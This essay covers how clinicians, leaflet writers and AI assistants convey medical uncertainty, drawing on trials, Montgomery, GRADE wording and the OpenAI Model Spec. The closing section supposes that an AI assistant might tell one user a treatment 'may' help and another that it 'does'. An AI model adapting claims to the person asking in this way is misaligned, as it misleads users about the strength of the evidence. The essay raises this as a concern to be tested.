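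Researchers also measured different things. Cox and colleagues asked people to choose between the doctors after seeing both, so participants knew what the confident one had left out. In the 1988 experiment, each viewer saw only one tape, so those who saw the confident doctor could not know that he might have had doubts. Most real patients also hear only one explanation, and they may report being perfectly satisfied with it even if they would have preferred a franker one.

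### Is lower satisfaction a harm?

Johnson and colleagues thought satisfaction mattered partly because earlier research had linked it to patients following medical advice, staying with the same doctor and making fewer malpractice claims. A woman who loses confidence in her surgeon and abandons a useful treatment has been harmed, even if everything the surgeon told her was true. Severe anxiety can also make it harder for patients to understand what they hear, which would defeat the purpose of telling them.

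None of these studies showed that admitting doubt had such effects. In Rhode Island, explaining more uncertainty made no detectable difference to which operation women chose or whether they followed their doctors' recommendations. An extra 1.14 points of worry on a scale from 0 to 10 is far less than the serious harm that could justify withholding material information under *Montgomery* or the GMC's guidance.

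Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a patient has made an informed decision. In the second of the 1988 tapes, the doctor left the room for a minute without explanation, as he might to consult a book or a colleague. Viewers liked him as much as the doctor who showed no doubt, and more than the one who opened the book in front of the patient. Judging doctors by these scores would therefore encourage them to look things up in secret.

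Satisfaction also depends on what patients expect. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* reports that hospital patients who wanted a larger part in decisions were less satisfied and trusted their doctors less. The researchers suspected that these patients expected more of their care. Doctors could raise their satisfaction scores by lowering patients' expectations, without improving care.

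Politi and colleagues suggest that some dissatisfaction may be unavoidable when doctors involve patients in decisions and inform them honestly. They point to other ways of judging a decision, such as whether the patient knows the options, has a realistic idea of the risks and benefits, and chooses what fits her preferences. A surgeon could make a woman with breast cancer happier for a while by claiming to know which operation is better for her. If she learns instead that nobody knows, she may be unhappy even though her decision meets all these standards.

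That does not excuse doctors who express uncertainty badly. In the 1988 experiment, two doctors admitted the same doubt and gave the same prescription, but viewers were more satisfied with the one who checked a computer than with the one who checked a book. When patients prefer one honest way of explaining a doubt to another, the doctor should use it, because the extra dissatisfaction is avoidable. Politi has since argued that clinicians can relieve some of the stress by acknowledging uncertainty consistently, showing patients how to cope with it and building it into the treatment plan.

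These studies measured people's reactions before anyone could discover that a confident doctor had been wrong, which favours confident doctors. Cox and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues questioned people just after the videos, and Politi and colleagues finished before the women had surgery. A patient who goes home content because her doctor called her headache harmless may feel very differently if she is back in hospital a week later with a bleed around the brain. She may also have waited longer to return because he sounded so sure.

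## How can patients decide how much they are told?

Most people in the study by Cox and colleagues preferred the doctor who admitted more doubt, but more than a third did not. Neither their education nor their answers to a questionnaire about uncertainty predicted which doctor they would prefer. A doctor therefore has to ask to find out what a particular patient would like to hear, and shared decision making provides several chances to do so.

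### Shared decision making, step by step

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) thought people used the term "shared decision-making" too loosely, and proposed four conditions for it: at least a doctor and a patient take part, both share information, both work towards agreement on the best treatment, and both agree on the treatment to carry out. This is more demanding than informed consent, which a patient can give by accepting a recommendation the doctor settled on before the appointment.

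Charles and colleagues developed the model for life-threatening illnesses with several possible treatments and "substantial uncertainty". They revised it in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), which separates the steps of a decision and lets the approach change partway through. For example, a patient may begin by leaving everything to her surgeon but want a say once she hears how long the recovery takes.

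*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) describes three steps for ordinary consultations. In choice talk, the doctor makes sure the patient knows that there is more than one reasonable option. In option talk, the doctor describes the options in detail. In decision talk, the doctor helps the patient work out what matters most to her and make a choice. She may do some of her thinking between appointments, with family or friends.

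*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) revised these steps after a consultation that included a survey of 316 clinicians. It replaced choice talk with team talk, in which the doctor also offers support and asks about the patient's goals.

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Berger (2014) suggested that work on shared decision making had perhaps paid too little attention to uncertainty, which affects all three steps. Suppose a man with an arthritic knee could have a joint replacement or try an exercise programme. In team talk, when his doctor invites him to choose, the doctor has to admit that neither option is clearly better, or the invitation makes little sense. Elwyn and colleagues say that some patients find this unsettling, and may feel abandoned if the doctor then leaves the whole decision to them.

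In option talk, the man needs to know how likely he is to have lasting pain after the operation, and how reliable that figure is. In decision talk, he has to imagine months of recovery and life with an artificial joint. He has experienced neither, so he may not be sure what he wants. More research on knees would not settle that, but talking to somebody who has had the operation might help.

Doctors do not always follow these steps. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation* analysed meetings in which specialists discussed cancer cases with the patients present. Option talk made up 78% of what people said, decision talk 17% and team talk only 5%. The professionals did not explicitly invite patients to take part in the conversation. In *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations*, clinicians said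 they did not separate option talk from decision talk. Combining the two may do little harm, but a doctor who skips team talk misses the most natural moment to ask how much the patient wants to know.

### Decision aids

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that explains the options for a particular health decision, with their benefits and harms, and helps patients think about which outcomes matter to them. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The trials covered 71 decisions and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

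People who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. The reviewers had high certainty in these results, and moderate certainty that people who used the aids were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The aids made no clear difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

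The trials also provide some evidence about time, which critics of *Montgomery* thought doctors would lack. When doctors and patients used an aid together, consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average. When patients used one beforehand, the length did not clearly change, but only five trials with 420 participants measured this.

People who know they have received a special booklet may say they feel better informed even if they are not, but this would not explain their higher scores on knowledge tests. The results show less about whether patients understand uncertainty, because the review's main outcomes do not separate knowing a figure from knowing how strong the evidence for it is. For example, a patient can know that a drug prevents five strokes in a hundred without knowing that the figure comes from one small study.

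A decision aid lets patients control how much they learn, because they can read it at their own pace, skip pages or come back to it later. But its designers choose what goes into it, so patients still depend on them to include the uncertainties.

### Declining to be told

Patients can also waive their right to some information. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor need not discuss the risks of treatment with a patient who makes it clear that she would prefer not to, just as someone may ignore the leaflet in a box of medicine. The doctor may have to judge whether she really feels that way, but the court said that this does not take medical expertise. A doctor who misjudges a patient's wishes therefore probably can't use the Bolam test to defend the mistake by showing that colleagues would have made it too.

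European human rights law also protects this choice. Article 10 of the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which the Council of Europe concluded at Oviedo in 1997, entitles people to know any information collected about their health. It also requires others to respect a person's wish not to know. People often call this the right not to know.

The AMA advises doctors to ask patients how much they want to be told before the information exists, if possible. If a doctor waits until a biopsy has shown cancer, "Do you want to hear the result?" sounds like bad news. Asking every patient the same question before the biopsy avoids this. But people cannot always predict how they will feel, so a patient who said she wanted no details should have a chance to change her mind later.

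Doctors can also let the patient choose at each stage how much to hear. In 2006, the AMA's ethics council held that doctors must offer every patient the chance to receive relevant information. It cited *Offering truth*, a 1993 article by the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman about cancer patients who did not know their diagnosis. In Freedman's approach, the doctor first asks what the patient understands about her illness, then offers to tell her more and follows her lead. A woman who says she has "some trouble with the stomach" might ask whether it is serious, hear that it is, and ask nothing more that day.

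Under the AMA's guidance on pacing, the doctor judges when to stop giving information, but with Freedman's method the patient does. She may stop the doctor before hearing something she needs to know, such as that an operation is possible only this month. The doctor can reduce this risk by telling her that she has a decision to make and by when.

### Whose wish is it?

The AMA tells doctors to honour a patient's request not to be told, or to have a chosen relative told instead, if the request seems to reflect the patient's own wishes. It also says doctors should explain to patients and their proxies why disclosure matters, and should consider whether anyone has coerced the patient, though it doesn't say how to recognise coercion.

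The most useful evidence of how much a patient wants to know is what she says when her relatives are out of the room. If she needs an interpreter, a professional is a better choice than a son who wants to keep the diagnosis from her. The doctor can ask who should hear the results and who should make the decisions as two separate questions, because she may name different people.

Families can influence a patient's decision without coercing her. Elwyn and colleagues base their model partly on relational autonomy, the view that people always make decisions within relationships and depend on one another. A woman who says, "My daughter deals with all this, and I sleep better for it", has made a choice, even if her family taught her to prefer it. But if she falls silent and looks at her daughter whenever the doctor asks a question, the doctor does not yet know what she wants.

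A patient may say "I'd rather not know" out of fear or because they are content not to know, and a capable patient doesn't have to give a reason. Elwyn and colleagues note that some patients at first decline to take part in the decision because they are wary of doing so. The doctor should therefore accept the answer for now and ask again when circumstances change. Being asked again is a small burden for a patient whose wish is settled, and it gives a patient under pressure another chance to speak.

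### Thirteen recommendations

Once a patient has agreed to listen, the doctor still has to explain the uncertainty. Medendorp and colleagues condensed the advice in their 47 publications into 13 recommendations for talking to patients about it. The evidence that they counted as supporting each one varies greatly:

| Recommendation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Warn patients that results may be uncertain | Two studies in which patients valued a warning before genetic tests |
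| Explore patients' preferences and ways of coping | Two studies in which patients wanted different amounts of information |
| Acknowledge uncertainty and explain the evidence | Three studies, including an experiment in which this gave people a more realistic idea of survival times |
| Vary how much uncertainty to express | Three studies, two of which found that explicit doubt reduced confidence in the doctor |
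| Describe the possible scenarios and what they would mean | Two studies, one in which cancer patients preferred to hear the best, worst and most likely cases |
| Explain in a clear, concrete and structured way | None |
| Use a calm voice and posture | One experiment in which visible hesitation reduced trust |
| Check understanding | One experiment, indirectly, in which people sometimes misread qualifying words |
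| Agree on plans and ways of coping | None |
| Provide some sense of control | Two studies of what carers and trainee doctors found helpful |
| Provide hope | Two studies, one of carers' views and one of what oncologists do |
| Respond to emotions and offer support | None |
| Emphasise continued involvement in the patient's care | None |

Even some of the supported recommendations have little evidence behind them. The study of oncologists found that they alternated uncertain bad news with reassuring news, but it did not show that this helped patients. Another publication warned that following bad news with good may give patients less chance to raise their worries. Ten publications recommended emotional support, but none of them tested it. Doctors don't need a trial before they treat a frightened person kindly, but they should not assume that a particular technique works just because many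 articles recommend it.

Two of the recommendations also conflict. Doctors should acknowledge uncertainty openly, but if a patient reacts badly to "I don't know", the doctor may do better to say something like "it is possible that the test shows you have this disease". Medendorp and colleagues attribute this to a tension between informing patients and protecting their well-being. A doctor can often do both, as long as the patient still notices the doubt in the softer wording.

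One suggestion in the review is harder to defend. According to Medendorp and colleagues, Han and colleagues advised in 2019 that doctors should communicate more uncertainty, and more precisely, when they want to increase a patient's autonomy than when they want to persuade her. A doctor who followed this advice would sound surer of the evidence whenever he preferred a particular treatment, and the patient would not get information she needed to disagree with him.

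Medendorp and colleagues often found advice to suit the explanation to the individual, but few practical suggestions for doing so. Eleven of the publications recommended exploring what patients want, which usually means asking them.

### The trouble with asking

Cox and colleagues argue that doctors cannot rely on patients to ask for information. Patients can't request information if they don't know it exists, as the court recognised in *Montgomery*, and few people with a headache would think to ask what a CT scan can miss. Other patients don't voice their worries or preferences. Cox and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which patients commonly didn't say what they feared they had. Relying on patients to ask may also widen existing inequalities, because some groups ask fewer questions.

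Cox and colleagues still want doctors to find out what patients prefer, as far as they can. They advise erring towards disclosure when this remains unclear, as it often will in an emergency department, but not when the patient has made it clear that she does not want the information. They call this approach utilitarian because it suits most patients.

British law already requires something close to this for the material risks of treatment. The proposal therefore makes the most difference for doubts that are not clearly material, such as an unlikely diagnosis that would not change what anyone does next.

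One objection to this default is that a patient who finds it hard to question a doctor may find it just as hard to interrupt one, so the default helps quiet patients who want to know more at the expense of those who want to know less. Another is that a doctor who says too little can add more later if no decision is urgent, but one who says too much can't make the patient forget the word "cancer".

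Counting preferences also ignores how strong they are. Ten people may slightly prefer the longer explanation while one lies awake for a week because of it, and the videos could not show how often that happens. The proposal also sets no limit on how much doctors should tell patients. A headache has many possible causes, and listing them all could overwhelm a patient.

These objections are much weaker when the doubt affects what the patient should do, because returning too late with a bleed is worse than an anxious evening. The default seems right for doubts of that kind. The doctor can offer to explain any others, and the patient need only say yes or no.

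An offer also partly solves the problem that patients can't make choices about information they don't know exists, because the doctor raises the subject. But the offer has to be specific enough to be meaningful, and a specific offer reveals some of the information. A patient who is asked "Shall I explain the chance that this is cancer?" learns that there is a chance. Before there are any results, the doctor can avoid this by saying that some people like to hear about every possibility, including serious ones, and others don't.

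### One short consultation

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is in an emergency department with a severe headache, waiting for a CT scan. The doctor explains that some people want to hear everything a scan can and cannot rule out, while others want only the main points, and asks Mrs Hall which she would prefer. Her husband answers that she worries too easily to be told the details. When he goes to move the car, the doctor asks her again. She says that she does worry, and that the main points will do.

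The scan is normal, and the doctor tells Mrs Hall the minimum: "The scan shows no bleeding. It can miss a bleed, though I think that's unlikely here. You could have a second test now, with a needle in your lower back, or go home and come back at once if the headache gets worse." This takes about fifteen seconds. The doctor mentions the doubt because otherwise Mrs Hall would have no reason to consider the second test. Since she wants only the main points, the doctor may leave out how often scans miss bleeds and what else might cause a headache, but may not say that the scan has ruled out a bleed.

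The doctor then asks whether Mrs Hall would like to hear the figures or what the second test involves. She doesn't want the figures but asks about the needle, so the doctor describes the test and mentions that it can itself cause a headache. Mrs Hall decides to go home.

If she had refused even the minimum and said, "Just tell me what to do", the doctor could have recommended one option without going through the risks of each. But she would still have needed to know when to come back, and it is hard to explain why a worse headache would matter without admitting that the scan might have missed something.

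Before the patient leaves, the doctor asks her to explain in her own words what the scan showed and what should prompt her to come back. If she says, "It was clear, so I can stop worrying", she hasn't understood that some uncertainty remains, and the doctor needs to explain it again in different words.

The AMA asks doctors to document the consent conversation. Mrs Hall's doctor records that she knows the scan can miss a bleed, that she declined the figures when she was alone, and that she chose to go home after hearing about the second test. The doctor also records when she should return. If she comes back that night, the next doctor can see what she has already heard and ask whether she wants the figures now.

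## Can medical information be made plain without overstating the evidence?

Mrs Hall's doctor explained what a normal scan could miss, and then checked that she had understood. The writer of a leaflet or web page can't check what readers have understood. Qualifying every statement may make readers give up or miss the point, but leaving the qualifications out may lead them to believe that a treatment works when researchers only suspect that it does.

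### What the guidance asks for

Many people struggle with ordinary medical information. Brach's *AHRQ Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit* cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had limited health literacy, meaning a limited ability to find, understand and use health information. The toolkit, now in its third edition, advises clinics on how to make themselves easier to understand. It is published by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency.

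Brach advises clinicians to focus on one to three points that the patient needs to know or act on, and to repeat them. Research cited in Brach's toolkit found that patients immediately forget up to 80% of the medical information they hear in a consultation, and that nearly half of what they remember is wrong. Brach also advises clinicians to use the words they would use with friends, such as "belly" for "abdomen". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) similarly advises people who write for the public to use the active voice, short sentences and short paragraphs.

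The toolkit recommends numbers instead of vague words. "Two out of 10 people gain weight with this medicine" is better than "few people get side effects", because patients interpret "few" differently. The numbers should be absolute, because halving a risk sounds impressive whether the drug lowers it from 6 in 100 to 3 in 100 or from 6 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.

Clinicians should then use teach-back, in which the patient explains the information in his or her own words, as Mrs Hall did. Asking "Do you understand?" isn't enough, because patients tend to say yes either way. Brach suggests asking what the patient will tell a partner about the visit. A patient who only repeats the clinician's words may not have understood them. Many clinicians worry that teach-back takes too long. The toolkit quotes a clinic where a trainee doctor's visits became shorter as she practised teach-back, but this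 evidence covers only her own visits.

A patient can pass this kind of check by correctly saying that she will take one tablet each morning and come back in a month, and still not realise that the tablets might not work. To find out whether she understands this, the clinician has to ask about the uncertainty directly, with a question such as "What will you tell your husband about how sure we are that this will help?"

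The CDC expects writers of public health materials to mention uncertainty. The user guide to its Clear Communication Index (CDC, 2014) lists 20 yes-or-no questions for scoring these materials, and one is whether the material explains what experts "know and don't know about the topic". The guide includes a sample text about medicines in pregnancy that states the uncertainty in plain language. Researchers have not tested many of these medicines on pregnant women, "so doctors are not sure if they are safe or not", and the text follows this with advice to ask their doctor.

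Training slides from CDC (2013) apply this item strictly. A text that covers only what experts know, or only what they don't know, scores zero on it. But the item is worth one point, like every other, and the pass mark is 90 out of 100. A text that loses only this point scores 95 if all 20 items apply and about 91 if only the 11 core items do, so a writer can pass without mentioning what experts don't know.

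Writers who follow the advice to keep to three points could also leave out uncertainty if they count it as a fourth point. But uncertainty is part of the claim it qualifies, so "this medicine may help" is one point, just as "this medicine helps" is.

### Plain language for everyone

AHRQ recommends "universal precautions", which means presenting health information so that everyone can understand and use it. The name comes from blood safety, where staff take the same care with every patient's blood because they can't tell whose is infected. Brach notes that clinicians can't tell by looking who needs help understanding health information, and that people who usually understand it well may not when they are tired, ill or anxious. Even a retired nurse may need the plain version when she has just learned she has cancer.

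The alternative is to guess how much each patient can understand and speak accordingly. In *Challenges and Opportunities*, a focus-group study, health professionals described gauging what patients understood without asking them directly. One doctor recalled an elderly woman who nearly starved after her brother died because she could not read, and so could not shop for herself. The doctor had not realised until then that she could not read.

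In *The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy*, Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020) reviewed seven studies that compared clinicians' estimates of patients' health literacy with the patients' results on a test or questionnaire. In six of them, clinicians often guessed wrong. They overestimated the literacy of 22% to 58% of patients and underestimated that of 5% to 29%, although the studies measured agreement in different ways. In one study, a reading test identified problems in 41% of patients, while the doctors thought that 90% had adequate literacy. Agreement was better in the seventh study but still only moderate, with a kappa score of 0.43, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

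Allen, Ghoora and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals' Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients*, asked staff at a London weight-loss surgery clinic to estimate how their patients had scored on two tests. Staff placed 61% of patients in the correct literacy group out of three. About 81% of the patients were in the top group, so staff would have been right more often if they had placed every patient there.

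Their estimates of numeracy, the ability to use numbers, were worse. When they guessed scores on a scale from 0 to 6, they were right 14% of the time, no better than chance, and most of their estimates were too high. Only six of the 31 patients could work out the carbohydrates in a food from its label, although 13 had qualifications beyond school level. The study is small, but it suggests that a patient who talks fluently about her illness may still not understand a percentage.

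Clinicians can't correct for these errors by always assuming slightly lower literacy, because the errors go in both directions. When the London staff misjudged literacy, they usually guessed too low. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors rated patients' health literacy lower than the patients did in 39% of cases and higher in 23%. The doctors' ratings were especially low for older patients, men and people with more than one chronic disease.

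Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. The London literacy test asked patients to pick out real medical words from a list that included invented ones, and patients told the researchers that this was particularly hard for people with dyslexia. Patients can also misjudge their own literacy. But a clinician in a consultation usually has even less information than a short test would provide.

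A doctor who overestimates how much a patient can handle uses jargon, which the patient may at least notice and ask about. Underestimating can be worse for disclosure, because a doctor who thinks a patient cannot cope with "may" might say "will", and the patient cannot tell that anything is missing. A wrong guess does much less damage if everyone gets the same plain account with the doubt included.

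When medical information is written plainly for everyone, a science graduate like Mrs Montgomery can still ask for exact figures, and a leaflet can print them further down. The CDC's advice to research an audience before writing is compatible with universal precautions, because writers can study a group without guessing about each reader. If writers know nothing about their audience, the CDC tells them to assume average to low health literacy.

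### Plain words for degrees of certainty

People who review medical evidence already have a set of everyday phrases for saying how sure they are. Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating for problems such as small studies, conflicting results or unpublished trials. The wording then follows from the rating, as it would here for a drug that seems to reduce pain:

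| Certainty | Wording | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces pain | The true effect is close to what the studies found |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces pain | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The drug may reduce pain | The true effect could well be substantially different |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the drug's effect on pain | The true effect is probably substantially different |

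A writer who simplifies the text can change "analgesic" to "painkiller", but not "may reduce" to "reduces".

The phrases work only if readers understand them as the reviewers do, and "may" is ambiguous. "This tablet may make you sleepy" usually means it makes some people sleepy, and doctors can be quite sure of that. In a Cochrane review, "this tablet may reduce pain" means the reviewers are not sure it reduces pain at all. A reader who knows only the everyday meaning will probably conclude that the tablet works for some people.

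*Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of Cochrane's plain-language summaries, in which readers ignored or merged the four levels of evidence quality, whatever words the writers used. In a later randomised trial, readers of an improved summary seemed to understand the quality of the evidence better. Büchter and colleagues are not convinced, because the summary contained catchphrases that may have helped readers choose the right answers without understanding them.

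### Do readers notice the difference?

Büchter and colleagues tested wording of this kind with Oroxil, their invented tinnitus drug. They asked members of a German online panel to imagine that they had tinnitus and had already tried several treatments without success. A computer randomly assigned 1,727 of them to read one of eight summaries, which contained the same numbers and differed only in how they described the uncertainty. The researchers excluded 94 people, nearly all because they had answered implausibly fast or given the same answer all the way down the page. After these exclusions, there were 1,588 answers to the main question, how effective the drug seemed.

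The table shows the three most common answers, and readers' average rating of the text's quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the summary said | Benefit proven | Benefit possible | Benefit unclear | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus | 15% | 52% | 28% | 3.51 |
| Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus | 11% | 51% | 29% | 3.59 |
| "May", and more research is needed | 10% | 53% | 28% | 3.60 |
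| "May", and the company has not published all its studies | 12% | 51% | 31% | 3.44 |
| "May", and the participants had worked with loud noise | 6% | 57% | 29% | 3.58 |
| "May", and few people took part | 8% | 52% | 31% | 3.60 |
| "May", few people and unpublished studies | 9% | 56% | 29% | 3.63 |
| "May", few people, unpublished studies and loud noise | 6% | 47% | 37% | 3.52 |

Changing "indicate" and "may" to "show" and "can" made no significant difference to how effective people thought the drug was. The share who considered the benefit proven was 4 percentage points higher with the bolder wording, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a group of this size. The trial doesn't rule out a real difference of up to about 10 points.

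Giving a reason for the doubt also changed little, whichever reason it was. Readers who saw three reasons were more likely to call the benefit unclear than those who saw two, but the difference was only just significant, and Büchter and colleagues advise caution about it. Readers who saw three reasons did not differ significantly from those who saw only one. Willingness to take the drug also barely changed, averaging between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 in every group.

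The trial gives more reason to think that "may" fails to convey doubt than that "can" is harmless. Even among people who read that studies show an effect, only 15% said that the benefit was proven, but the others may not have doubted the evidence. Every summary also gave figures for how many people responded to treatment, and a reader who sees that a drug helps some people and not others may answer that it "may possibly help". That answer is about the size of the effect, while the researchers wanted to know how far people trusted the evidence. Büchter and colleagues think that most of the public doesn't separate the two.

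Uncertainty may still affect some decisions. People in the scenario had a condition that had already resisted several treatments, and they were offered no alternative to the drug, so many had little reason not to try it. Büchter and colleagues suggest that uncertainty might matter more to someone choosing between two drugs. They also say that the difficulty of explaining uncertainty is no excuse for withholding it.

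### One finding, four versions

The evidence on cognitive behavioural therapy for tinnitus shows how a simpler text can keep the uncertainty or lose it. This talking therapy helps people change how they think about and respond to a problem. In the 2020 Cochrane review *Cognitive behavioural therapy for tinnitus*, Fuller, Cima and colleagues combined ten trials, with 537 participants in total, that compared the therapy with no treatment or a waiting list. By the end of treatment, people who had the therapy scored about 11 points lower than those who did not on a 100-point scale of how much tinnitus affected their lives. The reviewers considered a 7-point difference enough to matter to patients. But they rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and they had no evidence on whether the benefit lasted six or twelve months.

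The table gives the finding in technical language, followed by three plainer versions. The school grades come from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses only the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word:

| Version | Words | US school grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy may reduce the impact of tinnitus on quality of life at the end of treatment. | 18 | 12 |
| This talking therapy can make the ringing in your ears easier to live with. | 14 | 7 |
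| This talking therapy may make the ringing in your ears easier to live with. | 14 | 7 |
| This talking therapy may make the ringing in your ears easier to live with. We are not sure that it works. Better studies could change the answer. If it does help, we do not know for how long. | 38 | 3 |

The version with "can" leaves out how confident the reviewers were. It means that the therapy works for at least some people, and the reviewers were not sure of that. The wording is friendly and clear, and it sounds modest because it does not promise that the therapy will help everyone.

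Changing "can" to "may" restores the reviewers' wording without adding a syllable, so the readability formula gives both sentences the same grade. A writer who checks only the grade will not notice that the uncertainty is missing. Readability formulas do not test whether a text is true, and CDC warns that they are a mechanical count and cannot establish that it is clear either.

Many readers miss the doubt in "may", so the longest version states it separately. It has more than twice as many words as the technical sentence, but it scores as much easier to read on the formula because the added sentences are short. The toolkit mentions a recommended level of fourth to sixth grade, so the writer could even use slightly longer sentences.

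The longest version leaves out the number of trials and the 11 points, because a score means little to someone who has never seen the questionnaire. Readers who want these details could find them further down the page. If four sentences are too many, the one about better studies can be cut, since it explains the doubt without adding to it. "We are not sure that it works" and the sentence about how long any help lasts should stay. How long it lasts could matter to someone deciding whether to give up an afternoon a week for treatment.

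### Which qualifications are worth the space?

Qualifications make a text longer, and readers who find it difficult may stop before the end. Büchter and colleagues found that people did not rate a text significantly lower when it gave more reasons for doubt, though the researchers had expected them to. The ratings, which covered how clear, comprehensible, interesting and credible the text was, were 3.60 with one reason, 3.63 with two and 3.52 with three.

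The researchers asked for people's opinions of the text but did not test their understanding of it. Only about one in eight participants had left education with a basic secondary qualification. Büchter and colleagues also measured health literacy and numeracy, but their main results combine all participants. The trial therefore suggests that most readers will tolerate three extra sentences, but it provides much less evidence about those who find reading hardest.

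A specific reason for uncertainty seems more useful than a general one. People who read that only a few patients had taken part in the studies rated the evidence slightly lower than people who read that more research was needed (2.89 against 3.14 out of 5), though the wording did not change what they thought of the drug. Still, "more research is needed" could follow almost any medical finding, so a writer short of space should cut it before cutting "only a few people took part".

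Sometimes a qualification matters a great deal to only a few readers. Büchter and colleagues give the example of an operation for shoulder pain that did no better than sham surgery in two trials. Few of the participants had an unusually hooked bone at the top of the shoulder, so the operation might still help people with one. A leaflet could put this detail under a heading that those patients would recognise, so that most other readers can skip it.

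Readers may also need an explanation of what an uncertainty means for them. Büchter and colleagues describe a trial of drug fact boxes, short tables of a drug's benefits and harms. Some of the drugs were so new that researchers did not fully know how safe they were, or had tested them only on a stand-in measure. For example, a drug might lower cholesterol without having been shown to prevent heart attacks. Explaining what these uncertainties meant changed the proportion of people who intended to take the drug by 12 and 19 percentage points. These changes were larger than those from any wording in the Oroxil trial, although the two trials used different drugs and questions.

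Where a summary states its doubts may matter too. The Oroxil summaries gave the reasons for doubt after the result. Psychological research suggests that people discount a claim more if they hear first that its source is weak. Opening with "We are not sure that this therapy works" might therefore lead readers to discount the result more than ending with it would, but the trial did not test this.

Büchter and colleagues also suggest a more drastic way to save space, which is to present an effect only when its certainty is at least moderate and call everything below that "unclear". The tinnitus leaflet would then say, "We don't know if this talking therapy helps." Most readers would notice the doubt, but they would no longer learn that the trials so far are encouraging, and some might dismiss a treatment worth trying. A publisher could reasonably accept that loss if every reader got the same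 sentence, whatever their schooling.

Before publishing, writers can check whether readers understand the uncertainty. CDC asks them to test materials on the intended audience and revise them, and says that no set of guidelines can replace this. Writers can't use teach-back with everyone who reads a leaflet, but they can borrow the method by giving a draft to a few people, including some who find reading difficult, and asking them how sure doctors are that the treatment works. If they answer "very sure" when the evidence is uncertain, the draft needs another sentence explaining the uncertainty.

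## How do AI assistants state uncertainty to different people asking about health?

An AI assistant writes a new answer each time someone asks a question, unlike a leaflet, which gives every reader the same sentences. Many people now ask AI assistants about health. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI tools for health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 28% used chatbots to get health information quickly and 25% to work out what was causing their symptoms.

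For some of these people, no doctor will correct a misleading answer. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 said a major reason for asking AI was that they couldn't afford a provider. Among all users, 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

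An assistant may have a lot of information about the person asking. In the same poll, 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. The wording of a question can also suggest how much schooling someone has had or how worried they are. Some of this information, such as whether the person smokes, should change the answer. But if an assistant tells one person that a treatment "may" help and tells another in the same circumstances that it "does", it has adapted the claim.

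### Developers' rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec to describe how its assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the damage from an assistant's mistakes, including avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, expressing uncertainty, and giving users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions", which is similar to the language of *Montgomery*.

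*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in an early-2025 edition of the Model Spec, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the lowest rank. An instruction or the context of the conversation can override a guideline, so an assistant that left out a doubt because the user wanted a one-line answer might still have been following the rules.

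The Model Spec also separates giving information from giving regulated advice. In one of its medical examples, as summarised on phosseini's personal website, a user feels dizzy. The assistant should mention possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a professional, but it should not try to diagnose the user.

An answer like this avoids claiming too much, but it may tell the user less about the uncertainty than the GMC expects a doctor to. A dizzy person who reads a list of causes still doesn't know which is most likely, or which would make waiting dangerous.

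OpenAI tests its models' health answers partly with physician-written rubrics, which list points that a good answer should include or avoid. HealthBench, the test OpenAI released in 2025, has separate themes for responding under uncertainty and for tailoring communication to the user's expertise. In an invented example about the talking therapy for tinnitus, criteria under the first theme might add points for saying that the evidence is weak and deduct points for calling the therapy proven. A criterion under the second theme might add points for using plain words when the user doesn't seem to be a clinician.

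Both criteria are sensible, but each applies to one conversation at a time. A model could score well on both themes without anyone comparing what it told a nurse with what it told a bricklayer about the same treatment. Testing whether the claim changes requires asking the same question on behalf of different people and comparing the answers.

### What the law requires

Rules on professional licensing, malpractice and medical devices cover the AI systems that hospitals use. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that consumer chatbots fall entirely outside these rules, although people ask them questions they once asked doctors.

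As DeVerna and colleagues describe it, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. It also requires platforms to label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. These labels identify text as machine-generated, which most chatbot users already know, but they don't indicate how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. DeVerna and colleagues want governments to impose equivalent disclosure rules specifically for AI-generated medical content.

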